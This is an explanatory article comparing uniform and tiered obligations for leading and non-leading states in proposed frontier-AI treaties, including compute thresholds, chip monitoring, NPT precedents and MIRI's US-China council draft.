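# Uniform and tiered obligations for leading and non-leading states in AI treaty proposals

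## What a treaty can vary between its members

A treaty can place the same duty on all its members, which is a uniform obligation, or sort them into classes and give each class its own duty, which is a tiered obligation. People who draft treaties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, disagree about which to use because states differ so much in their ability to build such models. The leading AI states are the United States and China, the two states with both developers who train frontier models and a large share of the world's AI chips. The non-leading states are all the others, from countries with sizeable national computing clusters to countries with almost no AI chips.

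Proposals for AI treaties take four approaches to the obligations of leading and non-leading states. Some set the same rules for every member. Some set equal limits but put the United States and China in charge of them. Others let the leading states keep what the rest give up, and others give the leading states heavier duties. No such treaty is in force.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023, which come from researchers and campaign groups such as PauseAI, not from governments. Governments have held summits, founded AI safety institutes and agreed on principles. The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training runs. Every AI treaty provision on compute limits or inspections is therefore still a proposal.

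### Compute, chips and thresholds

Most of the drafts regulate a model by its training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. A developer trains a model by feeding it data in batches and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch, which takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. People write totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

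A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it or stop it. The rationale is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and that more capable models can do more harm. Scholefield and colleagues describe the threshold as an initial filter, used to identify models that need closer examination, not to determine whether they are dangerous. Domestic law already uses such thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, and a Biden administration executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. Treaty drafts mostly set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

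Two problems with compute thresholds affect how a treaty treats its members. Scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, so compute is only a rough proxy for risk. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year. Drafters therefore provide for revisions, at least once a year in one draft, while other researchers want them as often as every couple of months. Whoever controls the revisions has considerable power over everyone else.

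Some drafts also set successive thresholds for training runs. Above the second, only a joint international laboratory may train a model, and above the third, nobody may. A draft with three thresholds can still be uniform rather than tiered, because the thresholds distinguish between training runs, not between states.

Training at this scale takes AI chips, processors built to carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The link between chips and thresholds is simple multiplication:

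training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, but runs at 40% of that in practice. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 2,900 such chips for 100 days, or half as many for twice as long. Because chips differ in speed, drafters often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

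The main practical argument for regulating chips is that an agency that knows where they are also knows, within limits, who could break a cap. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier research, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find the hardware, suppliers can withhold it, and both can count it. The concentrated supply chain makes this easier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which compare chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to build a bomb. The comparison has limits, because a chip that can train a forbidden model can also forecast the weather. Carl Robichaud, a funder of nuclear security work writing in Asterisk, accepts that outsiders can locate and observe a large computing cluster, but points out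 how hard it is to tell whether its owner is using it for good or ill.

### The four things that can differ

Drafters can make four things equal or unequal between members, and they can decide each one separately.

The limits cover what a state must not do or let its developers do, such as training above a threshold. Monitoring covers the declarations, measurements and inspections an agency uses to check that a state keeps its commitments. Arms control specialists call these safeguards, and they may include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another member's request. The power to decide covers votes, vetoes, revising thresholds and judging whether a member has cheated. Costs and benefits include who pays for the agency, who gives up profitable work, and who gets access to chips, models or technical help. A treaty can also affect such access for states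 outside it. Under "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out.

An invented example shows how a treaty can be uniform in one of the four respects but not in the others. Arland has a million AI chips, Borland has twenty thousand and Corland has two hundred. They sign a treaty under which nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the limits are uniform. But any site with more than 50,000 chips must host resident inspectors, while smaller sites send in a form once a year. The members can change the cap only if Arland agrees. Each pays for the agency in proportion to its chips, and Arland must let the other two use its models at cost. Delegates could truthfully describe this treaty as either uniform or unequal,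 depending on which terms they meant.

The example also shows that a treaty can tier its terms in two directions, by giving the leading state privileges or by placing extra burdens on it. Arland, the leading state, has a veto over the cap, but it must also accept resident inspectors, pay larger dues and share models. Advocates of placing more burdens on leading states often borrow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from environmental law. Under this principle, all states share a duty, but those with more capacity, or more responsibility for the problem, carry more of it. Calling a treaty "tiered" doesn't establish which states benefit, and since one treaty can tier in both directions, a critic has to examine each clause.

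A treaty can define its tiers by naming states or by setting a criterion. Arland has its veto by name, so it will keep the veto even if Borland overtakes it. The inspection rule uses a criterion, so if Borland builds a site with 60,000 chips, it will get resident inspectors without an amendment to the treaty. Names are clear but can become outdated. Article 23 of the Charter of the United Nations still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the five permanent members of the Security Council, although the People's Republic of China and Russia have held those seats for decades. A criterion continues to apply as circumstances change, but it invites evasion. A state with 80,000 chips could spread them over two sites to avoid resident inspectors.

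### The structure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

According to Hatz, nuclear models appear dominant in AI proposals that deal with catastrophic risk and international security. Debates about tiers in that setting soon turn to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which has them. Governments signed the NPT in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. In the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the tiers differ in all four of the things a treaty can vary between its members.

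A state's obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on whether it counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX defines as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The article doesn't name them, but its criterion is in effect a fixed list, because the date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and no other state could ever qualify. India, which tested a device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Anyone proposing a cut-off for an AI treaty, by date or by compute, also has to choose whether states can qualify later or the group is fixed from the start.

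The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets different limits for its two classes of members. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or acquire them. Neither article requires the nuclear-weapon states to stop making weapons for themselves.

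The monitoring rules in Article III require each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. But the article bars both classes of state from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material.

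Under Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. The five nuclear-weapon states are therefore a closed tier with a permanent veto, while the other members with a veto form an open tier that changes with the Board's membership.

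In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Articles IV and VI. Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also requires members "in a position to do so" to help develop such uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard for the needs of developing areas. Capability defines this tier, so it includes non-nuclear-weapon states with an advanced industry. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The wording is the same for all members, but only some have nuclear arsenals to give up. Robichaud observes in Asterisk that the duty has no timeline. Almost every state has since joined the treaty. Its oldest dispute is over whether the five nuclear-weapon states have honoured their side.

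### Sovereign equality and consent

International law allows a treaty to treat its members differently, and the founders of the United Nations evidently thought this compatible with sovereign equality. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and each member has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size. Yet Article 27 requires the concurring votes of the permanent members for any Security Council decision that is not procedural.

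Sovereign equality usually means equal legal standing. States differ in wealth, population and power, but each has the same capacity to hold rights and to make or refuse treaties. *Equal or Unequal* (Li 2016), a law review article on the old complaint against "unequal treaties", separates inequality in how a treaty is made from inequality in its content. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general code on how treaties bind, voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, but it has no such rule about lopsided terms. On this view, a state that freely accepts heavier duties than its neighbour is exercising its sovereignty and cannot later use the imbalance as a reason to escape them.

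No international court has ruled on whether unequal content alone can void a treaty. Belgium brought the only case that could have settled the question, against China over a treaty of 1865, but the two governments returned to negotiations before the Permanent Court of International Justice could decide. Li himself would allow a challenge only in exceptional cases where the terms severely damage a state's sovereignty, as when it cedes territory. Governments also never agreed on what counts as "force". Western states wanted the word confined to military force, many Asian and developing states wanted it to include economic and political pressure, and the conference that adopted the Convention left the question open. If the leading states cut off chips to a country until it signed an AI treaty, its consent would be valid under the narrow definition but could be open to challenge under the broad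 one.

The need for consent also protects states that decline to accept a treaty's limits. When the United States complained that Nicaragua had armed itself excessively, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that no rules limit a sovereign state's armaments except those it has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to all states without exception. The ruling concerned weapons, but a cap on training compute seems unlikely to bind an unwilling state any more readily. The one obvious way to bind such a state is through a Security Council decision, which all UN members have agreed to carry out, but the United States and China can each veto one.

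## The case for one set of rules for every member

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so its drafters need terms that very different governments would sign. The simplest are the same limits for everyone. Most people who favour uniform limits fear that developers will lose control of a very capable AI system, and think this could happen in any country that built one.

### The Miotti and Wasil draft

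*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) contains the full text of a proposed treaty with one set of rules for every member, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Most of the duties begin with "Each State Party", and no article sorts countries into classes. Miotti and Wasil revised the paper in 2025 but did not change the articles.

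Article II requires every member to prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Systems between that and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP stay legal, but anyone who develops or uses one must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Members must also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all fields), however little compute went into them. The prohibitions cover both military and civilian systems.

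These thresholds are low. At 40% of their top speed, about 290 H100s would reach the Moratorium Threshold in 100 days, and one would reach the Danger Threshold in a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI describes as near the frontier, took four to five times as much compute.

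The ban extends to "deployment, transfer, possession and use", so it would cover existing models trained above the cap. DeepSeek and OpenAI have each published such a model for anyone to download, and every member would have to stop its citizens from using them. This is severe, but it would also prevent developers who trained above the cap before the treaty from keeping their lead. MIRI's own draft lets people keep using older models.

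Article I defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue that much of a modern training run doesn't count. Redrafting the definition would easily fix that.

A more serious gap is that the treaty doesn't settle who controls changes to the thresholds. Under Articles III and X, the members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Article VI assigns adjusting them to an international agency, but the members promise only to negotiate about that agency. No article contains a voting rule, so a state with no AI industry might end up with an equal vote on the cap or almost no say, depending on a later negotiation. The agency may also lift the Moratorium Threshold once it has "compelling evidence" that human-level AI can be built and deployed safely. But Article II bans human-level AI regardless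 of the threshold, so the members would presumably have to amend that article too.

This agency is the only body that might be exempt. Article VI makes it responsible for research on highly powerful AI systems and how to control them, but does not specify whether it may train models above the cap for that research. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil proposed a joint laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in another 2023 paper to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty does not include the consortium.

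The remaining duties are also the same for all members. Each must test plans for halting a dangerous training run (Article IV). Each declares its large concentrations of advanced chips, though the draft gives no figure for "large", and agrees to negotiate a protocol for outside inspections (Article V). Members promise to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI (Article VII), set up a hotline between leaders and protect whistleblowers (Article VIII), and may adopt stricter rules at home (Article XI). Article IX, on ending the AI arms race, closely follows the disarmament article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The withdrawal clause also closely follows that treaty, allowing a state to leave when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but requires six months' notice instead of three. Miotti and Wasil have in effect used that treaty's language without its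 division of states into two classes.

Enforcement is less equal, because members must report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where both leading states have a veto. The draft has no penalties of its own, and Article XII leaves disputes between members to consultation and other peaceful means of their choice.

### Three other proposals

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation sets the same limits for every state but makes an exception for one institution. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25, so the laboratory could use up to 250 times as much compute as any government or company. It would also research AI safety, including how to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the treaty would set up an international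 commission. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for similar measures, including compute thresholds that fall as training methods improve, a shared laboratory modelled on the European physics centre CERN, and a commission to monitor compliance. It also calls for giving outsiders access to safe models, to reduce the incentive to race.

PauseAI has changed its proposal several times. The 2024 version called for all UN member states to sign a treaty banning the training of any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety was guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). A system would count as more powerful if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. An international agency would approve new training runs and deployments. PauseAI also wanted individual countries, above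 all the United States, to pause immediately, but didn't expect any of them to hold back for long while others continued.

PauseAI (2025) used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in place of the comparison with GPT-4, which had scored about the same. It also no longer demanded that every UN member sign. It called the involvement of the United States and China "crucial", asked for "buy-in from all countries", and wanted a negotiating process that no single country could veto. PauseAI (2026) added a collective veto, under which a large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, or object to the instructions and values its developers gave it.

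Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, models above an unspecified compute threshold would be audited during development. If AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that its developer paused. The rules would ideally cover private, public, civilian and military projects, and the proposal expressly rejects an exemption for an international research institute.

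The institutes would also set and revise the threshold, and members would have less equal influence over this because most countries have no institute. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official one when they wrote, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. They cite a suggestion to create regional institutes for countries without their own. They also cite a warning that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own jurisdiction. The American institute would then usually judge American models, and applying the same standard to every member would depend on officials in each leading state being willing to rule against their own companies.

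| Proposal | States covered | Limit | Who decides | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Any state that joins | No system above 10^24 FLOP; safeguards above 10^21 | Yearly conference and a future agency; no voting rule | None stated; the agency may research powerful systems |
| Bilge | States that join | 10^23 FLOP for states and companies; 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone | International commission | Joint laboratory, up to the higher limit |
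| PauseAI | All UN members in 2024; "buy-in" from all countries in 2025 | No general model above 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or a set capability, unless safe | International agency; coalition veto on deployment from 2026 | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Must include the United States and China to work | Pause when the risk is unacceptable; compute threshold for audits left open | AI safety institutes | None |

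### The arguments of principle

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from August 2025, makes the central argument that the treaty has to cover the whole Earth because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If developers can't control a system, it doesn't much matter which government they answer to.

This is plausible for loss of control but weaker for misuse, where the harm depends on who has the system and what they want to do with it. A government that mainly fears cyberattacks has some reason to worry more about its rival's models than about its own. Even for loss of control, the argument establishes only that the limits must apply wherever someone could build a dangerous system, not that nobody should have permission to build one. Bilge could accept the premise and reply that a joint laboratory without commercial rivals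 is less likely to lose control than a company in a race. That reply depends on how much care reduces the danger. A careful laboratory may be a great deal safer than a careless one if the main problem is haste, but it is hardly safer if nobody knows how to control such systems.

Opponents of exemptions also worry about precedent. Once a treaty lets one party exceed the cap, its members have accepted that some states can be trusted to do so, and every large state can claim to be one of them. Changing the cap doesn't solve this. If it is so low that runs above it are harmless, governments will have good reasons to want exceptions, for medicine or defence. If it is high enough that runs above it are dangerous, an exempt laboratory's runs above the cap will be dangerous too.

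The worry about precedent applies most strongly to exemptions for particular states. India, shut out of the top tier of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, never joined it, and a government in the same position under an AI treaty might stay out for the same reason. A joint laboratory is different because it would belong to all the members, so none of them could demand equal treatment with it. However, the host government could seize its models. Refusing a laboratory would also mean giving up possible benefits. Scholefield and colleagues list joint research among the incentives that might attract signatories, and cite a suggestion that it could draw technical talent to the bodies overseeing an agreement.

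Advocates can also claim that a single rule is easier to verify. If every member has the same cap, any training run above it is a breach, whereas exemptions require inspectors to establish also whether the run belongs to an exempt party and whether that party's chips and models have stayed where they should. Exempting one laboratory at a known address would add little work, but exempting five states with hundreds of data centres would make verification much harder.

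The kind of limit probably matters more for verification than the number of membership classes. Scholefield and colleagues note that PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that a limit based on them may be hard to enforce. The Danger Threshold in the Miotti and Wasil draft is the same for every member, but no agency could monitor every chip capable of crossing it in a month. Each member would have to enforce it domestically and decide which safeguards are good enough. Two states could then apply the same clause very differently without either clearly breaking it.

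The last argument is about status. Under a uniform treaty, no government has to permanently give up what another may keep. This matters to states that expect to grow, because a country with few AI chips today may have many in twenty years. By signing a treaty with permanent tiers, its leaders would give up future options as well as present ones.

Whether a uniform treaty puts states on an equal footing depends partly on how it treats existing models. PauseAI's proposal restricts new training runs and deployments but doesn't specify whether developers must withdraw models above its limit that they already have. If developers can keep them, the leading states stay ahead even though the text doesn't single them out. The Miotti and Wasil draft avoids this by banning the possession and use of such models. Neither proposal takes away the leading states' chips or engineers, so those states would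 still have a head start once the cap was lifted. The same cap can also affect large and small states very differently while it is in force.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing international agreements and observes that it remains unclear what conditions should determine when the limits relax. Miotti and Wasil leave that decision to the agency, based on its reading of the evidence. PauseAI accepts that the problem of controlling such systems may be unsolvable, in which case the ban would never end. A non-leading state would want to know the exit conditions before it signed, since whoever applies them decides how long every member stays under the same rules.

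### Whether the leading states would sign

One objection to equal limits is that they place the greatest burden on the states least willing to accept them. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would barely affect a country that has never trained a large model, but it would require the United States and China to stop the work in which their companies have invested most.

PauseAI's answer rests on reciprocity. Even if each leading state would most like to continue while its rival stops, and least like to stop while its rival continues, they can agree if both prefer a joint halt to a race. An equal cap is then a natural bargain, provided each can verify the other's compliance, because each receives the same concession it makes. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a bargain in the 1991 START treaty, which limited each to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The comparison is imperfect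 because both kept enough weapons to destroy each other, whereas a low compute cap would end frontier training altogether. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer in that respect, since it bans a whole class of weapon for all its members.

Reciprocity fails if either state thinks the danger is small or expects to win the race safely. Treaty wording will not change those beliefs, so advocates of uniform rules must first persuade both states that the danger is serious and that neither can expect to win safely. Advocates can also fairly argue against exempting the leading states to get their signatures. Those states are the most able to build the systems the treaty is meant to prevent, so exempting them would leave most of the danger in place.

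The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is partly an attempt to reduce what states must give up to join. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an early statement of the idea, observes that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, since human-level AI may still be far off and the technology does a lot of good in the meantime. Under the conditional version, a leading state at first only gives up some secrecy and pays for audits. This makes signing easier but postpones the hard decision. By the time an institute declares a risk unacceptable, the state concerned will have more invested in the model and a stronger reason to dispute the finding. Evaluations are too immature to settle such a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive.

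The other inducements in the literature mostly suit non-leading states, because shared technology and access to markets attract countries that lack them. Scholefield and colleagues think a trade rule against non-members could be a powerful incentive for others if the United States and China adopted it, but this assumes those two have already joined. Leading states might gain some customers by sharing technology, but that is a modest reward for giving up frontier training.

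Miotti and Wasil's treaty could start without the leading states, because it enters into force 60 days after any two countries have ratified it. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. Early entry into force would let willing governments set up the yearly conference and begin negotiating the agency. But if only states with few chips joined, the cap would prohibit almost nothing its members were about to do, and countries outside the treaty would keep training models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement in which all members face equal limits, but an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China governs by unanimous consent. PauseAI has moved the other way, toward a coalition veto under which a leading state that had built a safe superhuman system would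 still need to satisfy countries with no frontier developers of their own.

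## Equal limits with the United States and China in charge

MIRI is an American research group whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published the full text of a treaty to halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets the same limits for every member but leaves nearly all decisions about them to the United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the rules.

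### The limits on every member

Each member promises not to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because capabilities are hard to predict, the working limits are on compute. No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, the same cap as in the Miotti and Wasil draft. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code in advance, let officials examine the training data, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no approval.

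Another cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, and no agency could stop people from using the copies, so the draft permits their use and bans only large modifications. American and Chinese companies would therefore keep their head start.

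The draft also closes the loophole in Miotti and Wasil's definition of a FLOP. It requires developers to count operations in 16-bit equivalents or in the format they used, whichever gives the higher total.

The hardware rules apply to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each member must find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which it updates every 90 days. It must give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and the Technical Body must approve the transfer. Companies can still own the hardware, though the owner of a small cluster may have to house it in a larger data centre and use it remotely.

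Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s to fit the compute thresholds. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore start an unapproved run, but reaching the 10^24 cap would be impractical. The same limit applies to a well-funded university laboratory and the world's largest data centre, with very different consequences for their owners.

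Every member must also restrict research into more capable AI, more efficient training and better AI chips, so a mathematician in a country with no AI industry would face the same restrictions as an engineer at OpenAI. Without these restrictions, a fixed compute cap would weaken as training became more efficient. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would produce a model that today requires about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may therefore use only techniques on an approved list.

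### The powers of the two states

The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto anything the Technical Body decides. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The Council can also veto exemptions. The Technical Body may let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology or safety testing if the Director-General considers the work safe. The caps would formally be the same for every country, but the United States and China would be the only governments that could decide who was exempt. They could accept exemptions for each other's laboratories and veto the same request from Britain.

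The United States and China hold some powers by name, regardless of who else sits on the Council. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP can start in any member state, inspectors from both countries must be present at the facility and approve it in writing. Inspectors from either country can refuse or demand changes. A Brazilian university planning a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about five weeks' work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and provides no appeal. Brazil could raise a formal concern under the article on disputes, but the Council would handle it.

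An American company would need a Chinese inspector's approval too, which would be a remarkable concession by Washington. Brazil would have no such power over a training run in California.

The Technical Body must also give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other countries and could place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research. As safeguards, inspectors may not take data out of a training facility, and a researcher's home government can oversee the interview. Even so, a German or Japanese company would be opening its code and data to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

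If the Council admitted Britain, it would gain a veto over the Technical Body, but British inspectors could not approve runs, because Article IV gives that power only to the United States and China. Changing this would take an amendment, which needs only the Council's consensus and then applies to everyone. Other members may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

This is harsher than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A member of MIRI's coalition that objected to an amendment could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Article XII's Protective Actions, which range from sanctions to sabotage and air strikes.

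In return, Council members pay the coalition's whole regular budget. With two members, that means the United States and China would fund the monitoring of everyone else. Other states would still have to pay for their own enforcement, including a domestic agency to supervise research.

### Whether either state could block an inspection of itself

Any member can request a challenge inspection, but Article X requires the Council to approve it by consensus. No provision requires a Council member to abstain when it is the suspect. If Germany requested an inspection of a suspected hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States could block it by voting no, even if China supported the request. China could do the same for a site in Sichuan, and either country could also block an inspection of an ally.

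A non-leading state has no such protection. If Germany suspected a site in Poland and the Council agreed, Poland would have to open it to inspectors within 24 hours. Poland could object to particular inspectors, since both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the team. No member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

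The same consensus rule would let either leading state block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Article XII lets any member attack a facility that is developing superintelligence, as a last resort, and the Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, it could also veto a finding that the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate.

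If one state vetoed an inspection, the other would have other sources of information. Declared facilities would be under continuous monitoring, both states would receive all the Technical Body's data, and both have satellites and spies. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. If the United States refused an inspection that China wanted, China would draw its own conclusions and could respond outside the Council.

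Most other members have no comparable intelligence services and would depend on the United States and China to catch each other's violations. That may work while the two are rivals. But if they agreed to raise the cap or train a powerful model together, the other members could not stop them by voting.

### The reasons for a council of two

Scher and colleagues argue mainly that no agreement can work without the two states where most frontier development happens, so it must accommodate their interests, and the distribution of votes should reflect the distribution of power. The draft also keeps the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. Neither government would trust an international agency's word that its rival was complying, so each needs its own inspectors and access to the evidence.

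The first reason explains why the United States and China would each want a veto, but not why the others should have no vote. The UN Security Council gives five states vetoes, and its ten other members still vote. The need for assurance also does not fully explain the power over training runs. An American inspector could learn what the Brazilian university was doing by watching and reading the code, without being able to forbid it.

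The case for speed is weaker, because two states that must agree can deadlock. The Director-General's emergency powers would help for thirty days, but after that, a single veto would restore the old threshold, however urgent the danger.

Another draft from the same circle shows that a larger council could also act quickly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for an international halt, and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft has the same compute limits and much of the same wording, but its governing body is far closer to that of an ordinary international organisation.

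| Matter | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Role of other members | Suggestions, and a review conference every three years | One vote each in a yearly conference that decides policy and the budget |
| Challenge inspection | Consensus of the Council | Majority of the Council |
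| Approval of runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
| Information on declared runs | Shared with the United States and China | Kept by the agency unless it finds a violation, then shared with all members |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale based on UN dues |
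| Amendments | Consensus of the Council | No member may object |

In the book's version, the Council has 24 hours to reach consensus on a change to the thresholds and then decides by majority vote. The Director-General has the same emergency powers as in MIRI's agreement. This council could probably act faster than one where either of two rivals can block any decision. Amending the treaty itself would be much slower, because any member could block an amendment.

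Inspections would also be harder to block, because approving one would take a majority of eight of the 15 members. The United States could not prevent a visit to Nevada by itself, and neither could the five permanent members together, since the ten elected members could approve it without them. To approve an inspection, the permanent members would need the votes of three elected members.

Setting the limits by majority vote is fairer to non-leading states, but the leading ones are less likely to accept it. Eight governments with no frontier developers could vote to tighten the limits on American and Chinese companies, or to loosen them against the wishes of both states. A US president who was willing to halt frontier training in return for a Chinese halt might well refuse to let that majority decide when it resumed. The United States and China seem more likely to sign MIRI's draft, but it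 gives other states less reason to sign.

### Buy-in and legitimacy

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once the United States and China lead a coalition. They think governments will want to join as they come to understand the risk. They also propose inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and economic sanctions against reluctant states. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment, mainly to non-members. The plan needs global participation because Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

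A government that stayed out could thus lose its chip supply and face sanctions, and if it tried to build superintelligence it could face military attack. Many would sign under those conditions. The drafters of the Vienna Convention failed to agree on economic pressure, so they left open whether such consent would be free. States that join mainly to avoid punishment also have less reason to report their own violations or search hard for hidden chips, but the plan relies on domestic authorities to find the smaller clusters.

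Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some countries have more bargaining power than others. They expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, to join only if joining serves their interests. They leave additional seats on the treaty's Council to negotiation, and a state with leverage over AI development might get one. The Netherlands is an obvious candidate because its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

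But each new seat adds a veto, which undermines the case for a small council. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, so France or India could reasonably conclude that they may never get a seat.

Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, so the agreement would fail without its cooperation, but Beijing regards it as part of China and is very unlikely to accept it as a member. The draft suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would accept inspections of its chip industry, its most valuable, without formal membership, a seat or a vote.

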